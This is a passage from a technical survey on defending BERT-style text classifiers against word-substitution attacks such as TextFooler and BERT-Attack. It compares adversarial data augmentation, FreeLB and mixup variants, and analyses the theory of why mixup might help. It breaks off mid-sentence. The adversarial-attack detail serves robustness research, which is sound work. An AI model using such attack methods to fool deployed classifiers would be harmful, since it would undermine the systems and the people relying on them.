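Their main objection is still that ADA covers so little of the search space. A review with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions, so sixteen adversarial copies would cover one in 3.8 million. The share is far smaller for longer texts. Li and colleagues let the attacks replace up to 30% of the words in a news item, with up to 50 candidates per word. An item of average length, 44 words, then has about 6 × 10³² possible combinations, before the check on meaning rules some out.

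These figures are correct, but they exaggerate the defender's problem, because the 60 million versions of the review contain only 50 different substitutions. If each substitution shifted the classifier's score by a fixed amount, regardless of the other words, a defender would have 50 shifts to correct. BERT is more complicated, since every word's vector depends on the others, but its outputs for the different versions are still related. Li and colleagues found that ADA doubled BERT's accuracy on AG News under attack by TextFooler, which would be hard to explain if every version needed its own training example.

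### The coverage argument, tested with geometry

Si and colleagues argue that interpolation can cover much more of the attack's search space than ADA. The virtual examples it creates are more numerous and varied than adversarial texts and lie closer to the original data, which should preserve accuracy on clean inputs.

Interpolation can, in principle, produce an unlimited number of blends. A training set of 1,000 texts has 499,500 pairs, and each pair has a different blend for every value of λ, though a program that makes one blend per text sees only 3,000 of them in three passes. Where the blends lie matters more than how many there are. Each pair's blends lie on a line segment, and the [CLS] vector of BERT-base has 768 dimensions. The segments fill none of the volume of that space, just as infinitely thin lines cover none of the area of a sheet of paper, however many one draws. Yoon, Kim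 and Park (2021), in *SSMix*, likewise object that mixing hidden representations yields points only on the line between two examples.

That alone doesn't refute the argument, since training at one point also affects the classifier's output nearby. The segments may be useful if they pass close to the synonym variants. Let x be the vector of a text, x′ that of its partner and v that of a synonym variant of the text. If θ is the angle at x between the direction of the variant and the direction of the partner, the segment comes within

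‖v − x‖ sin θ

of the variant, provided that θ is below 90° and the segment is long enough. At 30° this halves the distance. At 90° or more, no blend is closer to the variant than the original text already was.

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 768 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.04, and at that angle the segment from x to a random partner comes less than 0.1% closer to the variant than x is. Even the best of 1,000 random partners would bring the segment less than 1% closer. TMix interpolates the vectors of all tokens, so its space has many more dimensions and the angles would be even closer to 90°.

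The best reply to the objection is that real hidden representations are not random. Fine-tuning separates the classes, an attack picks substitutions that push a text towards another class, and partners from that class lie in roughly the same direction. In the upper layers, where TMix and SMix do their mixing, θ could therefore be well below 90°. But the mixed label would then be slightly wrong. If a variant of a positive review lies near a blend that is 70% positive and 30% negative, the variant should still be labelled fully positive. Training on the 70% label helps if the model currently classifies the variant as negative, but once the blend is more than half negative, its label gives more weight to the wrong class.

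AMDA, proposed by Si and colleagues, adds adversarial texts to the training set before mixing. A segment between a text and its own adversarial version would run through the region that matters for robustness, and both ends would have the same label. But random pairing seldom produces such a segment, and most segments join unrelated texts. With 1,000 texts and one adversarial version of each, the chance that a text is paired with its own adversarial version is about 1 in 2,000 per draw.

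The claim that blends stay closer to the original data holds for their average but not for every individual blend. With random pairs, the average of all the blends equals the average of the training texts, whereas adversarial texts can shift it. But an individual blend may be far from any real text. AG News, for example, has four topics of similar size, so about three in four random pairs cross topics, and an even blend of a sports item and a business item may not resemble any real news item. A small α keeps most blends near a real text, but they then cover little beyond the training data. A large α moves them into regions with no training texts, so they are no longer close to the original data. Apart from coverage, mixup may still make a classifier smoother in general.

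Some defences choose more relevant points to train on. Li and colleagues describe region-based training, which covers the whole region spanned by the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. Each synonym variant is a corner of that region, so the training is guaranteed to cover every synonym on the defender's list. The weakness of this approach is its reliance on that list. On AG News under TextFooler, one such method, DNE, had an after-attack accuracy of 44.9% when it used the attacker's synonyms and 28.7% when it used its own. Another, ASCC, had 39.0% and 28.2%.

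### Moving one text in its worst direction

Gradient-based adversarial training also works on vectors, but it needs no partner. It takes the embeddings of a single text and shifts them in the direction that raises the loss most. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, adapted the idea to models such as BERT and RoBERTa. If X stands for the embeddings of a text, y for its label, L for the loss and f for the model with parameters w, the aim is

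min over w of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(X + δ), y) ].

The inner part looks for the worst shift δ no longer than ε. The outer part adjusts the model so that even this shift does little damage. The label stays the same, on the assumption that such a small shift can't change the meaning.

FreeLB starts from a small random shift δ. It computes the loss, moves δ a fixed distance along the gradient, and shrinks it if its length exceeds ε. It repeats this K times, collecting the parameter gradients, and then updates the model once with their average. Training therefore uses K shifted copies of each text and requires K passes through the network instead of one. Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to improve clean accuracy, more than robustness. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, FreeLB raised the overall score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of RoBERTa-large from 88.5 to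 88.8.

Zhu and colleagues call their adversary strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can shift embeddings in ways that no real word would. This holds only if ε, the maximum size of the shift, is large enough to reach the synonyms. If the embedding of "marvellous" is farther than ε from that of "terrific", FreeLB never tests that substitution. Li and colleagues found that raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 1 increased accuracy on AG News under TextFooler attack from 30.5% to 36.1% and then to 45.8%, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.9% and 95.5%.

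They then removed the limit altogether and took more steps, up to 30 per update, under the name FreeLB++. The figures are for BERT under TextFooler, with clean accuracy first and after-attack accuracy second:

| Training | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% / 19.1% | 92.1% / 10.3% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% / 31.6% | 93.0% / 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% / 51.5% | 93.2% / 45.3% |

Si and colleagues had set gradient-based training aside in a footnote, citing earlier work that found it ineffective against attacks on text. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that this dismissal was too early. But Li and colleagues invented FreeLB++, and it didn't come out ahead in every test. Under BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to propose replacement words, FreeLB++ scored 41.8% on AG News, while ordinary FreeLB scored 43.9%.

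The obvious drawback is the added computation, since 30 steps mean 30 passes per update. Even a few steps can take too much compute. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) uses FreeLB on the smaller model in its logical reasoning system but drops it for the larger one, where a method that needs less compute gave the same consistency. FreeLB remains a standard baseline, and *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) runs it with three steps.

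Mixup takes much less compute because it moves each example toward a random partner instead of searching for a direction. For robustness to synonyms, a short move in a harmful direction seems better suited than a long move in an arbitrary one.

### Splicing two real texts

SSMix, by Yoon and colleagues, mixes two texts without averaging their representations. It replaces the least salient run of consecutive tokens in one text with the most salient run of the same length from the other. A token's saliency is the size of the loss gradient at its embedding. The label is mixed in proportion to the token counts, so if two of ten tokens come from a positive text, the label is 20% positive.

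SSMix produces text made of real words, though it may not be grammatical. The label is also questionable, because SSMix inserts the words that matter most but sets the label by the number of tokens replaced. If "absolutely wonderful" replaces two unimportant tokens in a ten-token negative review, a label of 20% positive probably understates the change.

In Yoon and colleagues' tests on BERT-base, SSMix scored 0.07 to 0.36 points higher than TMix on each of six GLUE tasks and two versions of TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for. SSMix took about twice as long to train because measuring saliency requires an extra forward and backward pass. The gains over no mixing need some caution. Yoon and colleagues first trained each model for three passes over the training data without mixing, then for five with it, and reported the best accuracy from either phase, so no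 mixing method could score below the model it started from.

In *TreeMix*, Zhang, Yang and Yang (2022) instead use a parser to divide each sentence into its constituents, such as noun phrases and clauses, and then recombine constituents from two sentences. They say this produces more diverse examples and teaches a model how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts.

The main practical differences between the methods are these:

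| Method | New training point | Label | Readable? | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA | Randomly edited copy of one text | Kept | Mostly | 4 to 16 more texts per original |
| Back-translation | Reworded copy of one text | Kept | Yes | Two translations per copy |
| ADA | Altered copy that fools a model | Kept | Usually | Hundreds of predictions per text |
| FreeLB | Shifted embeddings of one text | Kept | No | K passes per update |
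| TMix and SMix | Average of two texts' vectors | Mixed | No | Almost none |
| SSMix | One text with a piece of another | Mixed by token count | Partly | About twice the training time of TMix |

Readability matters mainly because it lets people check the generated examples. A person can read through a hundred back-translated reviews and discard the bad ones, but can't do the same with a hundred averaged vectors.

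### Turning a virtual example back into a sentence

In *inversedMixup*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make such checks possible. They connected BERT-base to a large language model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, through a small trainable layer called an adaptor. BERT turns a sentence into one vector, the adaptor converts it into an input for the language model, and the language model tries to write the original sentence.

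Kong and colleagues first trained only the adaptor, on a large body of unlabelled text. They then alternated between fine-tuning BERT on the labelled task and readjusting the adaptor. Without this second stage, accuracy on AG News with one labelled text per class fell from 77.7% to 56.4%. Finally, they averaged the vectors of two labelled sentences, used the language model to generate a sentence from the average, and added that sentence to BERT's training data.

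Their examples come from TREC. Mixing "What is the Milky Way?" and "What year was Mercury discovered?" equally produced "What is the name of this planet?" The two originals ask for a description and a number, but the new question asks for the name of a thing. Mixing 90% of a question about the average speed of horses at the Kentucky Derby with 10% of one about Phi Beta Kappa (λ = 0.9) produced "What is the average speed of a taxi in New York City?" This still asks for a number, so a label that is 10% "description" doesn't fit.

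Kong and colleagues call such mismatches manifold intrusion and found them at every mixing weight they examined, more often near one half. GPT-4o's judgments of 100 generated sentences showed the same trend. The sentences are suggestive, but they don't reproduce the virtual examples exactly, because the language model has learned to produce fluent sentences and will do so even from a vector that matches no sentence. A TREC question also normally has one type, so almost any readable question will clash with a soft label. The mismatch may come partly from translating the vectors into words, a step that isn't used when training a classifier on the vectors.

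To reduce the problem, Kong and colleagues had the language model assign each new sentence a single label, which gave better accuracy than the soft labels at every mixing weight they tested. They compared the complete method with EDA, back-translation and ordinary mixup of sentence vectors, using BERT-base and ten random seeds. "Full" means about 5,000 training texts:

| Dataset and labelled texts | No augmentation | EDA | Back-translation | Mixup | inversedMixup |
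|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers, 1 per class | 47.7% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 51.6% | 54.9% |
| Yahoo! Answers, 10 per class | 62.1% | 62.6% | 62.1% | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| Yahoo! Answers, full | 69.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| TREC, 1 per class | 36.8% | 36.7% | 38.7% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| TREC, 10 per class | 72.2% | 66.6% | 69.4% | 73.1% | 74.1% |
| TREC, full | 96.0% | 94.7% | 96.0% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
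| AG News, 1 per class | 70.1% | 68.1% | 70.5% | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| AG News, 10 per class | 83.6% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| AG News, full | 90.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

The advantage of inversedMixup over ordinary mixup is less certain than it looks in the table. It was statistically significant in five of the nine comparisons with few labels. When Kong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead of LLaMA, the lead on Yahoo! Answers with one text per class shrank from 3.3 points to 0.6. When GPT-4o assigned the labels, accuracy on AG News with one text per class fell from 77.7% to 69.4%, although GPT-4o is the stronger model. Part of any gain presumably comes from the language model's knowledge of the classes, which ordinary mixup doesn't use.

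The middle columns are more useful for comparing word edits with vector averaging. With few labels, mixup raised accuracy on all three datasets and usually did better than EDA and back-translation. With the full training sets, it lowered accuracy on all three by 0.3 to 1.2 points, and back-translation did better each time. If the blends do stay close to the original data, that was not enough to protect clean accuracy here. Kong and colleagues ran no attacks, so their comparison doesn't show which approach makes a classifier harder to fool.

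## Why should interpolation make a model harder to fool, and where does the argument fail?

There are geometric reasons to doubt the coverage argument, but mixup might protect a classifier in another way, by making its output change slowly around each training example. A small change to an input would then have little effect on the output. *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about small attacks based on this idea, but the theorem's conditions are very different from those of synonym swaps on BERT.

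### From mixed labels to penalties on the slope

With two classes, write the label y as 0 or 1 and let s(x) be the classifier's score for an input x. The predicted probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and the cross-entropy becomes

loss = log(1 + e^s) − y·s.

The label appears in the loss only through the product y·s, so the loss on a label that is 70% one class and 30% the other is 0.7 times the loss on the first class plus 0.3 times the loss on the second. Training on the soft label is therefore the same, on average, as training on one of the two original labels picked at random with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

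Now call the example that supplied the label xᵢ and the other one its partner r. Seen this way, mixup is ordinary training with unmixed labels, on inputs that have moved part of the way towards a random partner:

x̌ᵢ = xᵢ + a(r − xᵢ)

Here a is the partner's share of the blend, 1 − λ. The coin favours the example with the larger share, so a is below one half on average. If λ originally comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, the mean of a is

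E[a] = α / (2α + 1).

For mixup to help, the randomly chosen label must sometimes be that of the more distant example. This fits a CIFAR-10 test by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, in which mixup brought almost no benefit when each blended image kept the label of the nearer original.

The next step is a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there. Zhang, Deng and colleagues expand the loss at x̌ᵢ in powers of a and get

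mixup loss ≈ ordinary loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃.

Let x̄ be the average training input, ∇s the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and ∇²s the matrix of its second derivatives. With averages over all examples i and partners r, the three terms are

R₁ = E[a] · average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇s(xᵢ)·(x̄ − xᵢ)

R₂ = ½E[a²] · average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) [∇s(xᵢ)·(r − xᵢ)]²

R₃ = ½E[a²] · average of (pᵢ − yᵢ) (r − xᵢ)ᵀ ∇²s(xᵢ) (r − xᵢ).

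R₂ is the easiest term to interpret. It is never negative, and it grows when the score changes steeply on the way from one example to another. It counts most where the model is unsure, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. R₁ multiplies the model's error on an example by the change in score on the way to the average input, and R₃ multiplies that error by the score's curvature. Both can be negative, so they don't always act as penalties.

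Such an expansion is accurate when a is small, but a averages one third at α = 1. Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested the expansion on a toy dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. The approximate and exact losses stayed close throughout training for both logistic regression and a two-layer neural network, but a language model with 110 million parameters is a much harder case.

### The bound on small attacks

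In logistic regression the score is a weighted sum, s(x) = w·x. Its slope is w everywhere and its curvature is zero, so R₃ disappears. Suppose an attacker may shift the input by any vector of length η or less. The worst shift goes straight towards the wrong class, and to second order the loss becomes

ordinary loss + η|y − p|‖w‖ + ½η²p(1 − p)‖w‖².

The mixup terms have the same form. If the average input is zero and the model classifies xᵢ correctly, the example contributes E[a]·|yᵢ − pᵢ|·|w·xᵢ| to R₁. It contributes at least ½E[a]²·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·(w·xᵢ)² to R₂. These match the two attack terms when

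ηᵢ = E[a] · |w·xᵢ| / ‖w‖ = E[a] · ‖xᵢ‖ · |cos(w, xᵢ)|.

The approximate mixup loss is therefore at least as large as the approximate loss under attacks of size ηᵢ. If training makes the first small, the second must be small too.

For this to hold, the model must classify every training example correctly, which large networks often do late in training. The data must also be centred, with an average input of zero. The theorems don't list this condition, but both proofs, for logistic regression and for neural networks, set the average to zero. Without centring, R₁ can be negative. If the average input lies deeper in the positive region than some positive example, moving that example towards the average raises its score and lowers its loss. Fixed inputs can be centred by subtracting their average before training, but the average of a hidden representation changes with every update.

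The version for neural networks covers fully connected networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several numbers. It requires that s(x) = ∇s(x)·x and that s have zero curvature almost everywhere. These networks meet both conditions if their layers add no constant terms. BERT meets neither because it has constant terms, smooth activation functions and attention.

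### How far the protection reaches

The cosine in the formula measures how closely an example's vector aligns with the direction in which the score changes fastest. If they are perpendicular, the radius ηᵢ is zero. In logistic regression without a constant term, |w·xᵢ|/‖w‖ is the distance from the example to the decision boundary, where the two classes are equally likely. The theorem therefore covers attacks up to a fixed fraction of that distance, and α sets the fraction.

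Suppose an example's vector has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with w, so it lies 3 units from the boundary. If w has length 1, the score is 3 and the model is 95.3% confident. The table shows how far the bound reaches and what the worst shift of that size does to the confidence:

| α | E[1−λ] | Radius | Confidence after the worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 92.9% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 88.1% |
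| 8 | 0.47 | 1.41 | 83.0% |

The fraction is always below one half, so no attack within the radius can reach the boundary. The theorem therefore limits the loss under attacks that wouldn't have changed the answer. Limiting that loss also gives little reason to expect the boundary to move. The worst shift multiplies every score by the same factor, two thirds at α = 1, and a model can compensate by lengthening w by half without moving the boundary. Mixup may well move the boundary through another part of R₂, which penalises large weights in directions where the data vary, but the proof drops that part to reach the bound.

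The theorem also gives one radius for all examples, based on the smallest cosine and the shortest input. Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured the cosines on 100 random points in ten dimensions, using a network with two hidden layers. The smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 before training to 0.061 after, while several points had cosines above 0.8. At α = 1, a cosine of 0.061 gives a radius of about 2% of the length of the shortest input.

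The paper suggests only that mixup by itself helps against small attacks, which tend to be single-step ones. It leaves open whether mixup combined with adversarial training could resist stronger attacks.

### Flatter hidden representations

Verma and colleagues give a different argument, specific to hidden layers. In their example, two red points and two blue points are placed so that two of the lines joining a red point to a blue one cross. The crossing point is halfway along one line, which gives it a label of 50% red, but close to the blue end of the other, which gives it a label of 5% red. No classifier can predict both labels for the same point. Ordinary mixup leaves the original points fixed, but when the mixing happens in a hidden layer, the layers below can rearrange them until the labels agree.

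The theorem describes the end state of this process. Let the hidden layer have D dimensions and let there be C classes, with D at least C − 1. Suppose also that the parts of the network below and above the layer, g and f, can represent any function. Then the mixup loss, measured so that a perfect match counts as zero, can fall to zero. The best f is a linear function,

f(h) = Aᵀh + b,

and every training example of class c can have a hidden representation of the form

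g(xᵢ) = H_c + eᵢ, with Aᵀeᵢ = 0.

H_c is a fixed point for the class, and eᵢ is any vector that A maps to zero. Each class therefore lies on a flat surface of D − C + 1 dimensions, parallel to those of the other classes. Moving within a surface does not change the output.

Verma and colleagues conclude that representations within a class do not vary in most directions. This follows when the layer has barely more dimensions than there are classes, but text classifiers have far more. For BERT-base's [CLS] vector and two classes, the surface has 768 − 2 + 1 = 767 dimensions, so the theorem removes only one direction. With the four topics of AG News, it removes three. The theorem also assumes that g can place each training example anywhere, and it does not cover where g would place an altered version of a training text.

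The measured flattening is stronger than the theorem requires. Verma and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and computed the singular values of each class's vectors in the first hidden layer. These values measure how widely the vectors spread in each of a set of perpendicular directions:

| Training | Largest singular value | Sum of the others |
|---|---|---|
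| No regularization | 51.73 | 78.67 |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 |
| Dropout | 28.83 | 77.47 |
| Mixup on pixels | 33.46 | 66.89 |
| Manifold Mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 |

Weight decay penalises large parameters, and dropout switches off random units during training. Only Manifold Mixup greatly reduced the sum of the smaller singular values, by 48%. However, its largest singular value also fell by 39%, so much of the change may come from the vectors being smaller overall. Shrinking every vector by the same factor wouldn't make a class's representations flatter, and later layers could undo it.

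*Pushing Boundaries* (2024) treats the last-layer vectors as free variables and works out which arrangement minimises the mixup loss. For blends within a class, the best vector lines up with that class's row of output weights, whatever the mixing weight. For blends across classes, the best vector is a combination of the rows, and the combination changes with the mixing weight. The paper links this arrangement to better calibration (how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right), but doesn't derive protection against attacks from it.

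### What happened with images

The first tests of Manifold Mixup against attacks used a single-step method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, whichever raises the loss. Verma and colleagues attacked each network directly and measured accuracy on the altered images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers:

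| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 36.32% | 21.49% |
| Mixup on pixels | 71.51% | 56.98% |
| Manifold Mixup | 77.50% | 65.91% |
| Training on seven-step attacks | 56.10% | 72.80% |

The figures in the last row come from an earlier paper by Madry and others. On CIFAR-10, Manifold Mixup more than doubled accuracy under attack and did better than a network trained specifically to resist attacks. But Verma and colleagues found no significant gain against multi-step attacks, which take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This matches the earlier ImageNet results for ordinary mixup.

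Verma and colleagues had expected this. Interpolation moves the decision boundary away from the data only in the directions of other examples, and a strong attacker can search for a direction it missed. The researchers also tested for gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still worked, so the gradients remained useful. But they may have become less reliable over a single long step, which would explain why attacks with more steps removed the benefit.

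Zhang, Deng and colleagues also use an FGSM experiment, on 1,000 SVHN images, to motivate their theory. The image evidence thus agrees with the theory that mixup helps against weak attacks, but it gives no reason to expect much help against strong ones.

Later work on images suggests that mixup can benefit from a stronger gradient penalty than its built-in one. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studied non-adversarial corruptions such as noise and blur. The mixup settings that gave strong resistance to these corruptions could also make calibration much worse. Adding an explicit gradient penalty greatly reduced the calibration error and kept most of the resistance, for both ordinary mixup and Manifold Mixup.

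### Does the argument carry over to text?

Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove their bound for mixing and attacking the same thing, the input. TMix and SMix mix hidden representations, while the attacker changes words. Let g be the layers below the mixing point and s the score computed from the hidden representation above it. A synonym swap turns the text x into x′, and the score changes by roughly

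∇s · (g(x′) − g(x)).

Mixing penalises steep slopes in s, but the mixup loss doesn't require the lower layers to give two synonyms similar vectors. Training on the blends also updates the lower layers, which may make the vectors more similar, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

A radius in hidden space also has no fixed meaning, because it depends on the scale of the vectors. If the lower layers doubled all their vectors and the upper layers halved their slope, every prediction would stay the same, but the radius in the bound and the distance between any two synonym variants would both double. Applying the bound to text therefore requires comparing the radius with how far real synonym swaps move the hidden vectors, which the theory doesn't estimate.

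The theory matches practice most closely when SMix is applied after the last layer. With two classes, the part of the model above the mixing point is then a logistic regression, apart from a constant term. But the theorem also covers the smallest part of the model in this case, and the twelve layers below the mixing point, which it doesn't cover, determine the representation of an altered text.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues analyse mixing in the hidden layer of a two-layer network with a squared loss and derive a penalty on the output weights. They use this penalty to bound the gap between training and test error, but they don't use it to bound the loss under attack. The penalty contains the factor E[(1 − λ)²/λ²], which is infinite when α is 1 or less, so the formula can't describe settings such as α = 0.2.

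*Noisy Feature Mixup* (2021) adds random noise to hidden-layer mixing and shows that this can improve robustness more than mixing alone. *NoisyMix* (2022) proves, under suitable assumptions, that its training approximately minimises an upper bound that includes an adversarial loss. However, the result can't be credited to mixing alone, because the method also uses noise and an objective that rewards stable predictions.

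Synonym swaps also differ from small shifts because each one replaces a whole word. An expansion around the original text may be inaccurate for a change that large. But the attacker has only a limited list of synonyms, so the defender doesn't need protection in every direction. Interpolation could protect the directions that matter if synonym swaps push a text towards examples of another class, as the best case for the coverage argument assumes.

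Text attacks also search in many steps. TextFooler queries the model hundreds of times per text, much like the multi-step attacks that removed mixup's benefit on images. But a text attack can replace only a limited number of words, and it relies on confidence scores instead of gradients. If mixup makes the score fall more slowly with each replaced word, the attack may have to replace more words or may fail.

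In theory, raising α from 0.2 to 8 more than triples the radius for a given model, so large values should protect better. Yet Si and colleagues found no value of α that worked best across their text datasets. This doesn't refute the theorem, because training with a different α produces a different model, with different distances to its boundary. But it suggests that the radius is of little practical use for choosing α.

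### When a blend lands on a real example

Mixup assumes that the correct label changes evenly from one example to another. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) give a counterexample from MNIST in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. An equal blend of a handwritten "1" and a "5" looks like an "8". Mixup labels it half "1" and half "5", but the dataset contains nearly identical images labelled "8". They call this conflict between labels "manifold intrusion", where the manifold is the set of all valid inputs.

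The proof that intrusion causes a conflict relies on each valid input having exactly one correct class, and therefore a one-hot label. Mixing two different one-hot labels, with nonzero weight on each, never gives a one-hot label. If the mixed input is itself valid, mixup must therefore give it a wrong label. No classifier can fit both that label and the real data, so the model underfits.

A film review that praises the acting and condemns the plot could lie halfway between an enthusiastic review and a hostile one in hidden space. If the dataset labels it positive, training on the review itself pushes its positive score up, while training on nearby blends pulls the model's confidence towards 50%. The soft label may describe this review better than the hard one, but lower confidence would also make the prediction easier for an attacker to flip.

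Guo and colleagues compared no mixing, ordinary mixup with its default α, and their own method, AdaMixUp, which learns a range of mixing weights for each pair. It also trains a discriminator, a small classifier that tells blends from real examples, and uses it to avoid blends that look real. These are six of their eight datasets, with test error rates:

| Dataset | No mixing | Mixup | AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
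| MNIST | 0.52% | 0.57% | 0.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53% | 4.24% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10, reduced to 20% | 7.68% | 7.88% | 6.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6% | 21.14% | 20.97% |
| CIFAR-100, reduced to 20% | 28.47% | 29.39% | 26.72% |
| ImageNet, small crops | 53.00% | 54.89% | 49.17% |

Ordinary mixup did worse than no mixing on four of the eight datasets, which Guo and colleagues attribute to intrusion. When they removed the discriminator on CIFAR-100, AdaMixUp's error rose from 20.97% to 24.75%, worse than ordinary mixup. This supports their explanation, but the discriminator shares most of its layers with the classifier, so it may also have helped as an additional training task. Alternatively, the default α may have been too large for the other datasets.

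Mixup hurt on the reduced image sets and helped on the full ones. Kong and colleagues found the opposite with text, where mixup helped when labels were scarce and hurt on the full training sets, possibly because BERT is already pretrained, while the image networks had to learn everything from the reduced data.

It isn't clear whether mixing in hidden layers makes intrusion less likely. If the network reached the ideal state in the flattening theorem, intrusion would be impossible, because blends of different classes would lie between the parallel surfaces, not on them. But when Guo and colleagues moved AdaMixUp's mixing to the layer before the output, its error rose from 3.52% to 4.94% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.97% to 22.21% on CIFAR-100. The discriminator's loss rose from at most 0.003 to about 0.49, so it could no longer reliably tell blends from real examples. Methods such as SMix that mix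 at the last layer may have the same problem, but the evidence isn't decisive, because Manifold Mixup improved on ordinary mixup for the same two datasets.

Blends can also conflict with each other, as in the illustration with crossing lines. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) points out that these conflicts can arise within the augmented training set, and that other blends fall outside the range of realistic inputs. The danger is greatest for pairs that are far apart, because the line between them is more likely to pass through a third class's region.

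### When training goes on too long

Wrong labels do more damage the longer training lasts. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup for up to 1,600 passes through the data, using no other augmentation. After about 200 passes, the mixup network's test accuracy kept falling even though its training loss still improved. The accuracy of the network trained without mixup did not decline in this way. The decline began earlier with smaller training sets and much later when cropped and mirrored copies of the images were added.

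The paper traces the decline to label noise. At a blend x̃ of x and x′, mixup gives each class j the probability λPⱼ(x) + (1 − λ)Pⱼ(x′), where P is the true probability of the class. The correct value is Pⱼ(x̃). The two values agree everywhere only if P changes linearly between examples. The paper's theorem states that the chance of a wrong label is at least half the largest gap between the two values for any class. This holds if a label is drawn at random from each set of probabilities, but it can fail if the label is the most likely class, which is the paper's definition. For example, if the true probabilities are 60% and 40% and the mixed ones are 70% and 30%, the most likely class is the same in both, so the label is correct despite the gap.

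To explain the timing, the paper analyses a simpler problem, in which gradient descent fits a linear model on fixed features. The parameters first move towards the correct solution and later drift towards one that also fits the noise. In the simplest case, the resulting bound on the excess error after training time t has the form

A·e^(−2ct) + B·(1 − e^(−ct))²,

where A reflects the distance that the model must learn to cover, B reflects the label noise, and c is the speed of learning. With A = 4 and B = 1, the bound starts at 4, falls to 0.8 and then climbs back towards 1. The U shape matches the experiments, but a bound with this shape doesn't prove that the error itself follows it. The analysis also concerns regression, not classification.

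An experiment on CIFAR-10 and SVHN provides more direct support. Switching from mixup to ordinary training at the right moment prevented the decline. Switching too early gave little benefit, and switching too late did not reverse the decline.

Mixup doesn't stop a network from memorising. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gave each CIFAR-100 image an additional, random label and measured how well a network could learn it. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network can only learn them by memorising. Larger values of mixup's α reduced memorisation, but a good deal remained even at α = 10.

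Over-training is probably a smaller risk for fine-tuned language models, since BERT needed only three passes through the labelled data, not 200. The risk is greater with only a few dozen labelled texts, because small datasets need more passes and accuracy declines sooner. A researcher can monitor accuracy on held-out texts and finish with ordinary training if it starts to drop. However, accuracy on clean texts may not show the best time to switch, because robustness to attacks could peak at a different time, and the over-training experiments didn't measure it.

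## What happens when mixup is combined with adversarial examples?

Mixup can make a classifier respond less steeply to changes in its hidden representations, but it gives the lower layers no information about which words are synonyms. Adversarial texts provide that information, so Si and colleagues combined the two in adversarial and mixup data augmentation (AMDA), called MixADA in their code and appendix. They published it in August 2021 and tested it on two older, fairly small encoders, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base.

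### How AMDA works

AMDA first uses ADA to enlarge the training set with texts that fool an ordinary fine-tuned classifier, called the victim model. It then fine-tunes a new classifier on both the texts in the enlarged set and blends of random pairs of them.

Mixup can blend two original texts, an original and an adversarial text, or two adversarial texts. If the attack adds one adversarial text for every four originals, a fifth of the enlarged set is adversarial. Random pairing joins two originals 64% of the time, an original and an adversarial text 32%, and two adversarial texts 4%. If every original has one adversarial version, the shares are 25%, 50% and 25%.

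The new classifier f minimises the sum of two losses:

L = Σ CE(f(x), y) + Σ KL(ỹ ‖ f(x̃)).

The cross-entropy (CE) sum is over real texts from the enlarged set, and the KL sum is over the blends. Ordinary mixup trains only on the blends, whereas AMDA's cross-entropy term keeps the real texts in training whatever the value of α. The model therefore still learns every adversarial text with a hard label.

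As α approaches 0, each blend becomes a single text from the enlarged set, and AMDA becomes ADA with two loss terms that serve the same purpose. AMDA mixes each text with a random partner, but *Adapters Mixup* (2024) describes it as mixing a text with its own adversarial version, so that training at λ = 0 uses only adversarial examples.

### Why the two parts might help each other

Si and colleagues argue that mixing covers more of the attack's search space, and they leave fuller theoretical analysis to future work. The slope argument suggests a more specific reason. Mixup can reduce the slope of the score above the mixing point, and training on adversarial texts can reduce the distance between the hidden representations of a text and its altered version. If both are halved, the change in score falls to a quarter.

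There is some evidence that training on adversarial texts reduces the distance between the representations of original and altered texts. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, trained BERT on texts from A2T, their fast word-substitution attack. They then compared the [CLS] vectors of original and altered texts under six attacks, and the average distance was smaller than in ordinary BERT for all six. This isn't conclusive, since the distance would also shrink if all the vectors became shorter, and their training didn't include mixup.

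Blends with adversarial texts may also spread the lesson beyond the texts that the victim got wrong. Let d be the shift that an attack causes in the hidden representation of text j. Mixing the altered text with another text i gives
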